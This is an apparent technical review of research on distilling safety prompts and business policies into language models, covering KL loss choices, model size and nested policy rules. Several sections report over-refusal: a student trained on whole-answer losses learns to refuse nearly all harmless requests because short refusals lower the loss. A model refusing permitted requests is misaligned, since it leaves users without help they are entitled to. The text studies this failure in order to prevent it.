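On-policy training can go badly wrong if the loss scores whole answers. Strauss and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to match Qwen3-8B on about 6,000 requests from WildJailbreak, half of them harmful. Both models' prompts included the same short instruction to refuse requests they considered unsafe. The teacher differed from the student in size rather than instructions, so this was not context distillation, but the finding concerns the loss, and context distillation can use the same losses.

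The teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless requests, and the student trained on whole answers refused nearly all of them. With a loss on single tokens, the student moved towards the teacher on both kinds of request, refusing fewer of the harmless requests and more of the harmful ones. This held for forward KL, reverse KL and a third divergence between them.

A token-level loss and a whole-answer loss can have exactly the same value, because the per-token KL(student‖teacher) terms on the student's own text add up to the KL between whole answers. The losses differ in what training can change to reduce that value. A token-level loss treats the student's text as fixed and corrects the probabilities at each position. With a whole-answer loss, training can also change what the student writes, including by shifting it toward text on which it already agrees with the teacher.

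Refusals are an easy way to do that because they are short and formulaic. Suppose a refusal has 20 tokens and a helpful answer has 300, and teacher and student differ by 0.02 nats per token in both. The difference then adds up to 0.4 nats over a refusal and 6 nats over an answer. The table compares two possible students on harmless requests:

| Student | KL from the choice to refuse or answer | KL from the rest of the text | Total |
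|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses 17.5%, like the teacher | 0 | 0.175 × 0.4 + 0.825 × 6 = 5.02 | 5.02 nats |
| Refuses everything | log(1/0.175) = 1.74 | 0.4 | 2.14 nats |

The student that refuses everything has less than half the loss of the one that makes the right decisions. A developer who watched only this loss would think training was going well.

Strauss and colleagues show that, at each step, a whole-answer loss changes the student's next-token probabilities as if it had a different teacher. If the real teacher gives a possible next token v the probability p_T(v), the effective teacher gives it

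p̃(v) ∝ p_T(v) · exp(−D(v))

D(v) is the student-first KL over the rest of the answer after v. In the example, the weight of a refusal is 0.175 · e^(−0.4), or about 0.117, and the weight of a helpful answer is 0.825 · e^(−6), or about 0.002. Normalizing these weights gives an effective teacher that refuses 98% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the real teacher.

In principle, this bias disappears as the student learns to continue helpful answers exactly as the teacher would, because D(v) then falls to zero for every opening. But a student that has begun to refuse everything writes few helpful answers, so it gets little practice continuing them.

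Strauss and colleagues also saw over-refusal when a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model learned from a 27-billion-parameter one. When they let the Qwen models reason before answering, the over-refusal came slightly later in training but still affected nearly all harmless requests. In some cases the student refused a request that its reasoning had classified as safe.

The bias might be weaker when teacher and student start from the same weights, because their continuations then differ only due to the policy prompt, which may have little effect on an answer to a harmless question. But answers are much longer than refusals, so small differences could still add up. Papers often write both losses as an average over the student's answers, so the training code is worth checking to see whether the gradient accounts for how the student's choices affect its later text.

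#### Which model comes first in a token-level loss

The order of the KL also affects how quickly a student learns to refuse. For a token v at a given position, Strauss and colleagues derive how strongly each loss pushes up its score:

- Teacher first: p_T(v) − p_S(v)
- Student first: p_S(v) · [ log( p_T(v) / p_S(v) ) + D_KL( p_S ‖ p_T ) ]

With the student first, the whole expression is multiplied by p_S(v), the student's probability of token v, so a token the student almost never writes gets almost no push. If the teacher opens with a refusal 90% of the time, the student does so 0.1% of the time, and "Sure" is the only alternative, the push toward refusal is 0.90 with the teacher first and 0.009 with the student first.

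Strauss and colleagues tested this by teaching a model to use programming functions that didn't exist when the model was released. Training with the teacher first or with an equal mixture of both orders worked quickly, while training with the student first was much slower. Most chat models already refuse some harmful requests, so the problem should be milder for safety. It could still matter for a policy that requires something unusual, such as a fixed sentence that the model would never write by itself.

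Fu and colleagues compared the three options for safety on Qwen3-0.6B:

| Loss | Harmful answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher first | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| Student first | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Equal mixture | 15.4% | 6.4% |

All three versions make roughly the same trade-off, in which fewer harmful answers come with more needless refusals. Fu and colleagues prefer the mixture because users notice needless refusals most. But on both measures, the mixture's results fall outside the range of the two methods it combines, which is hard to explain by the direction of the KL divergence. Fu and colleagues trained each version with one random seed, so chance may account for some of the differences.

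### Copying only the refusals that are wanted

Some developers deliberately train the student to differ from its teacher. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) use a teacher that refuses almost everything and try to pass on only its refusals of harmful requests. They make this teacher without a prompt. They extract a direction associated with refusal from the model's internal activations on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions, then add it to the activations while the model runs.

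This teacher refused 96.5% to 100% of 805 harmless instructions, according to a language-model judge. The students refused 1.2% to 4.0%, according to a simpler search for refusal phrases, and the untrained models refused 1.4% to 2.2%. When the phrase search is used for both teacher and student, their decisions match on at most 8% of these instructions. This is very low fidelity by the usual measure, but Li and colleagues intended it, so on harmless requests the student should be compared with the untrained model.

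Two features of the training keep the student from learning the teacher's over-refusal. The student trains on 100 harmful requests and no harmless ones, so it never trains on the teacher's refusals of harmless questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. The loss also covers only 50 vocabulary tokens connected with refusing, such as "Sorry" and "illegal".

The distilled models varied widely in how much of the teacher's safety they reproduced. The table gives the average rate of harmful answers over seven test sets. Its last column is for the untrained model with a short system prompt forbidding harmful content.

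| Model | Untrained | Steered teacher | Student | Share of the gap closed | Untrained with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% | 0.07% | 0.91% | 70% | 0.74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% | 0.00% | 1.48% | 68% | 4.46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% | 0.00% | 4.06% | 23% | 2.44% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% | 0.00% | 3.54% | 6% | 0.69% |

Li and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for the Llama models, which may be why those students changed so little. The restricted loss may also have contributed to the shortfall. A full KL divergence is lowest when the two distributions are equal, but this loss leaves out most of the vocabulary, so its minimum is elsewhere. Each remaining term is p·log(p/q), where p is the student's probability and q the teacher's, and it is smallest when p is q/e, or about 37% of q. If the teacher gave the refusal tokens a total probability of 0.99, the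 loss would be lowest when the student gave them only 0.36. With 100 requests in batches of four, training lasted only about 25 steps, so it may have ended well before this limit mattered.

Rescaling the 50 tokens' probabilities to sum to 1 removes this mismatch. When Li and colleagues did so, the Qwen2.5-7B student's rate of harmful answers fell from 1.48% to 0.21%, close to its teacher's, but its average score on general ability tests fell from 69.2 to 66.1.

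For three of the four models, the version with the short system prompt gave fewer harmful answers than the trained student. Li and colleagues didn't train any students from the system-prompted models, so their results don't show how much of that protection context distillation would have kept.

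## How the gap varies with model size and policy complexity

The claim that distillation works better in large models could mean that they follow the policy prompt better, learn more of the prompted teacher's behavior, or lose less of their other abilities. Only the second meaning concerns fidelity, and violation rates alone don't measure it.

Suppose a policy prompt lowers the violation rate from 60% to 30% in a small model and from 30% to 1% in a large one, and the distilled students reach 31% and 5%. The large student is much safer, but the small student is the more faithful copy because it reproduces 97% of the prompt's reduction in violations, compared with 86% for the large student.

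### Harmful answers by model size

Fu and colleagues tested on-policy training on five models from two families, Qwen3 and R1-Distill. The R1-Distill models are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model. The table gives averages over three tests of harm, two of over-refusal and five of reasoning and coding, before and after training.

| Model | Harmful answers | Over-refusal | Reasoning and coding |
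|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9% → 15.4% | 1.7% → 6.4% | 51.7 → 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2% → 3.9% | 0.2% → 11.9% | 71.4 → 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3% → 1.9% | 0.8% → 6.2% | 84.0 → 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3% → 32.3% | 0.7% → 6.3% | 61.2 → 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8% → 8.8% | 0.3% → 4.1% | 73.0 → 71.8 |

In both families, larger students give fewer harmful answers. From the smallest model to the largest, training removed 77%, 92% and 93% of the harmful answers in Qwen3, and 56% and 84% in R1-Distill. The Qwen3 trend reverses when measured in percentage points. The rate of harmful answers fell by 50 points at 0.6B and by 25 at 8B, because the 0.6B model had a much higher rate before training.

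Over-refusal didn't rise or fall steadily with model size. The 1.7B student refused 21% of the harmless requests in WildBenign, compared with 8% for the 0.6B student and 11% for the 8B student. Some of the 1.7B student's low rate of harmful answers may therefore come from refusing more often in general. The differences between sizes could also be due to chance, since each model was trained only once. In smaller trials with the same safety prompt, the 1.7B model's refusal rate on WildBenign averaged 19%, with a standard deviation of 18 points across different amounts of harmless training data.

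The R1-Distill comparison mixes size with another difference, because DeepSeek built the 1.5B model on Qwen and the 8B model on Llama.

The large students are also less safe under attack than their low rates on fixed requests suggest. When an attacker model revised its prompts, it succeeded in 34%, 17% and 13% of attempts against the Qwen3 students, from smallest to largest, and in 26% and 21% against the R1-Distill students.

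### How well each size follows the prompt

Fu and colleagues' table has no row for the prompted teacher, so readers can't calculate the fidelity gap from it at any model size. If the prompted Qwen3-8B gives harmful answers 0.5% of the time, its student gives them nearly four times as often and has closed 95% of the gap between the baseline and the teacher. If the teacher's rate is 4%, the student is safer than the teacher and has closed 109% of that gap.

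R1-Distill-1.5B follows the strong safety prompt much less well than the smaller Qwen3-0.6B. On HarmBench, the teacher flip rate, which is the share of answers harmful without the prompt that became safe with it, was about 62% for R1-Distill-1.5B and about 93% for Qwen3-0.6B. The R1-Distill-1.5B student was already somewhat safer than its teacher, so copying the teacher more closely would not make the student safer.

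The ThinkSafe filter gives another measure of prompt-following. For each model, the table shows how often Lee and colleagues rejected its prompted answers to harmful requests as unsafe, then how often it gave harmful answers on HarmBench without the refusal instruction.

| Model | Prompted answers rejected | HarmBench before training | HarmBench after training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.8% | 68% | 40% | 41% |
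| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.3% | 53% | 29% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.4% | 38% | 10% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.2% | 35% | 9% | 74% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 12.9% | 67% | 53% | 21% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 2.9% | 57% | 40% | 29% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 0.5% | 52% | 27% | 48% |

Larger models in each family followed the instruction more reliably.

### How much the student absorbs

Larger students seem to absorb more in the ThinkSafe results, but the share of the gap each one closed can only be estimated, because Lee and colleagues don't report the prompted models' rates on HarmBench. Fu and colleagues' medium prompt is similar to the ThinkSafe instruction, though more detailed. It made about 86% of Qwen3-0.6B's harmful answers safe, and 40% of R1-Distill-1.5B's. If the ThinkSafe instruction worked equally well, both students closed about half of their gaps, even though Qwen3-0.6B cut its harmful answers by 41% and R1-Distill-1.5B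 by only 21%. On this rough estimate, the two students differ because one model follows the prompt better than the other.

The small students' shortfall also depends on how many weights the training can change. When Fu and colleagues used ThinkSafe to train all the weights instead of small adapters, harmful answers on HarmBench fell by 91% for Qwen3 0.6B, 86% for 1.7B and 98% for 8B. A model with 0.6 billion parameters is evidently large enough to learn to refuse most of these requests.

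Model size makes little difference to ThinkSafe's results above 4 billion parameters. The students' error rates, averaged over three tests of harm and one of over-refusal, were 5.1% at 4B and 4.5% at 8B. Lee and colleagues also report 3.0% at 14B and 5.6% at 32B, apparently averaged over the same tests. The 32B model was already slightly worse than the 14B model before training.

Measured in points, the choice between off-policy and on-policy training matters most for small models. Fu and colleagues found that on-policy training raised the composite safety score above ThinkSafe's by 5.5, 3.1 and 0.3 points for the three Qwen3 models, and by 8.9 and 2.3 for the two R1-Distill models. But a model that already scores 96 out of 100 has little room to improve. As a share of the errors that ThinkSafe left, the improvement was 25% to 32% for four of the five models. It was only 8% for Qwen3-8B,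 where the on-policy student gave slightly more harmful answers than the ThinkSafe student.

### What the student loses elsewhere

The reasoning and coding average changed by −3.7, +0.6 and +2.5 points for the Qwen3 models, from smallest to largest. This resembles the 2021 coding results, in which a prompt hurt small models and helped large ones. The R1-Distill models don't fit the pattern, since the 1.5B model lost 0.3 points and the 8B model lost 1.2.

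Separating the tests changes the picture for Qwen3 too:

| Model | Mathematics and science | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −5.8 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +5.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.1 | +8.0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| R1-Distill-8B | −0.6 | −2.2 |

All five students' average scores in mathematics and science fell. The Qwen3 losses shrink with model size, but the gains come entirely from coding. Qwen3-8B's score on HumanEval rose from 83% to 93%, an increase of 17 of the test's 164 problems. The same model improved almost as much on HumanEval after training on SafeChain, so the gain isn't specific to on-policy distillation. The limit of 4,096 tokens per answer may explain it, because a model that learned to reason more briefly would finish more of its programs.

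ThinkSafe raised the smallest R1-Distill model's average over four reasoning tests by 3.5 points, the largest gain in that family, while the 8B model's average fell by 0.1. Among the Qwen3 models, the two smallest lost up to a point, and the 4B and 8B models gained more than 2. The Qwen3 results therefore give some support to the idea that safety training harms reasoning more in small models, but the R1-Distill results give none.

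The training method can matter as much as size. When Ye and colleagues distilled their safety prompt into a 3-billion-parameter student, on-policy training roughly preserved the student's accuracy on medical questions, which was about 4 points higher than with off-policy training.

All these comparisons are with the untrained model, so they don't show whether the prompt had changed the teacher's abilities in the same way.

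### Context that a small model can't use

A small model can benefit from distilling a context that would hurt it as a prompt. Ye and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write mathematics notes, with advice such as fixing one position when counting circular arrangements. Smaller Qwen3 models could do worse with the notes in their own prompts, but on-policy distillation from an 8B teacher that had the notes in its prompt improved the 1.7B and 4B students.

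This suggests that a student doesn't have to understand a long context to learn the behavior it produces in a larger model, which the 2021 experiments left open. As in those experiments, though, learning from a larger model may account for some of the improvement.

The share of the gap that distillation closes also depends on which prompted model serves as the reference. Suppose a small model solves 60% of problems alone, 58% with the notes in its prompt and 64% after distillation, while its 8B teacher solves 79% with the notes. Distillation then closed 21% of the gap to the teacher but −200% of the gap to the small model's own prompted version, because the notes lowered that version's score.

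If a small model doesn't reliably follow a long safety policy in its prompt, a developer could distill the policy from a larger model that does. The fidelity test would then have to compare the student with the larger model, and the student might copy some of that model's other behaviors.

### Larger students and the restored prompt

Model size may also change the effect of putting the policy back in the prompt. Wang and colleagues used the same 8B teacher to train Qwen3 students with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on their safety classification task. When they restored the policy prompt, the larger students got wrong a larger share of the questions they had answered correctly without it.

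Average answer length also rose with student size, from 80 to 88 to 97 tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer answers leave more room for the effects of the prompt to build up, but they didn't test this. Another difference is that only the 8B student started as a copy of its teacher. The number of answers involved is also small. In the main experiment, the 8B student lost 5.5% of its correct answers, or about 21 questions.

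On other tasks in the same paper, though, restoring the prompt overturned a smaller share of the larger student's correct answers. On medical questions, it overturned 15.7% for Llama-3.2-3B and 10.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. In mathematics, the figures were 15.9% for Qwen3-1.7B and 7.1% for Qwen3-8B, even though answers there are much longer. The mathematics answers were sampled at random, so some would have changed anyway, especially for the weaker model. Still, these results give no general reason to expect a larger student to be more sensitive to the restored prompt.

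### Policies with nested conditions

An instruction to refuse harmful requests is about as simple as a policy can be, but real policies have many rules, often with exceptions. In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how this complexity affects training a policy into a model's weights.

They built a program that generates artificial business policies for an agent that looks up records and completes tasks. It can vary two kinds of complexity separately:

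- **Breadth:** A policy of breadth five defines five tasks, each of which requires the agent to work out five values.
- **Depth:** This is the number of nested if–else conditions needed to work out a value. An airline's baggage rule, for example, may depend on the customer's membership level and then on the cabin class.

The agent succeeds only if it carries out the whole sequence of actions correctly.

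Deeper policies were harder to follow, even with the full text in the prompt. At breadth five, Qwen3-32B completed 82% of tasks at depth one, 62% at depth two and 53% at depth three. Qwen3-8B completed 59%, 36% and 33%. But Qwen2.5-32B, an older model the same size as Qwen3-32B, completed only 7%, 4% and 1%, so size doesn't predict performance well across model generations. The scores also seem to vary between test sets, since the paper elsewhere reports 85% for Qwen3-8B at breadth five and depth one, compared with 59% here.

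Liu and colleagues then trained the two 32B models on 1,000 to 30,000 worked examples, replacing the policy with a short identifier. In a second version, they first trained the model on material generated from the policy, including paraphrases, questions and answers, and simulated cases. The table shows the share of tasks completed at breadth five, with 30,000 worked examples:

| Model and depth | Full policy in prompt | Worked examples | Policy material, then worked examples |
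|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, depth 1 | 82% | 78% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B, depth 2 | 62% | 42% | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B, depth 3 | 53% | 36% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, depth 1 | 7% | 98% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, depth 2 | 4% | 59% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, depth 3 | 1% | 52% | 85% |

The trained Qwen3-32B fell short of the prompted model at every depth. With worked examples alone, the shortfall was 4 points at depth one, 20 at depth two and 17 at depth three. The policy material reduced it to 2, 5 and 6 points. Breadth mattered much less. At depth one with worked examples alone, the shortfall grew from 2 points to 6 as the number of tasks rose from three to twelve.

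After training on worked examples, Qwen2.5-32B far outperformed prompting because the examples contained correct actions and carefully written reasoning. A faithful copy of the prompted model would have completed almost none of the tasks at depth three. This training therefore isn't context distillation, and the 85% measures ability rather than fidelity.

Another test with Qwen3-32B comes closer to context distillation, because the model itself wrote the reasoning in the worked examples. This raised the success rate at depth three from 36% to 46%. Adding the policy material raised it to 58%, compared with 53% for prompting. Liu and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the 5-point lead over prompting may not be reliable.

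#### How many examples a policy needs

With 1,000 worked examples, Qwen3-32B completed 3% of the tasks at depth one. It needed 5,000 to reach 41% and 30,000 to reach 78%. Adding the policy material raised the result with 1,000 examples to 44%, but that material can include 125,000 simulated cases for a policy with five tasks and depth two.

Learning to refuse takes far less data. In their flip-rate experiments, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on 96 harmful requests and up to 960 harmless ones. With the strong prompt, its rate of harmful answers on HarmBench fell almost as low as it did after training on 40,000 requests. The other two models benefited more from the full set, but most of their improvement also came with the small set. These models could already refuse, whereas a model has to learn an invented business procedure from scratch.

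A detailed safety policy probably falls somewhere in between. The model may already be able to refuse a request for drug doses and to describe an overdose, but it still has to learn which requests the developer's policy allows.

#### Changing the policy later

Training also made Qwen3-32B much worse at following a different policy. When Liu and colleagues put a new policy of depth three in the prompt, the untrained model completed 53% of tasks. After training on 30,000 worked examples, it completed none, and after training on the policy material as well, it completed 5%. When they told the trained models about changes to parts of the original policy, the success rates were 0% without the policy material and 25% with it.

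General instruction-following scores barely changed, from about 44% before training to between 43% and 45% afterwards. A developer who ran only a general test would miss the problem. If the same thing happened with a safety policy, adding an urgent correction to the prompt might have little effect.

Asking the model about its policy isn't a reliable check either. After training on the policy material and 1,000 worked examples, Qwen3-32B scored 59 out of 100 on questions about the rules, compared with 76 for the model with the policy in its prompt. With 30,000 examples, that score fell to 13, even though its success rate on tasks that required applying the rules rose from 16% to 47%.

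#### From business rules to safety rules

On τ-bench, a more realistic test of customer-service agents, the prompted Qwen3-32B succeeded on 31 of 115 tasks (27.0%). The trained model succeeded on 27 (23.5%) with worked examples alone and 33 (28.7%) with the policy material as well. These differences are too small to show which approach is better.

The scoring also exaggerates how much a similar gap would matter for safety decisions. At breadth five, a task fails if any of its five values is wrong. At depth three, the prompted model succeeds on 53% of tasks and the trained model on 36%. If errors were independent and nothing else went wrong, the prompted model would get each value right 88% of the time and the trained model 82%. A safety decision often depends on one rule, so the gap of about 6 points per value may be a better guide than the 17 points per task.

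Even so, a gap of that size would be serious if it occurred on the exceptions in a safety policy. A student model might learn to refuse requests about drugs but miss the exception for overdose signs. Most harmful requests in a standard test would not reveal this mistake, so a developer would need test prompts for each branch of the rule.
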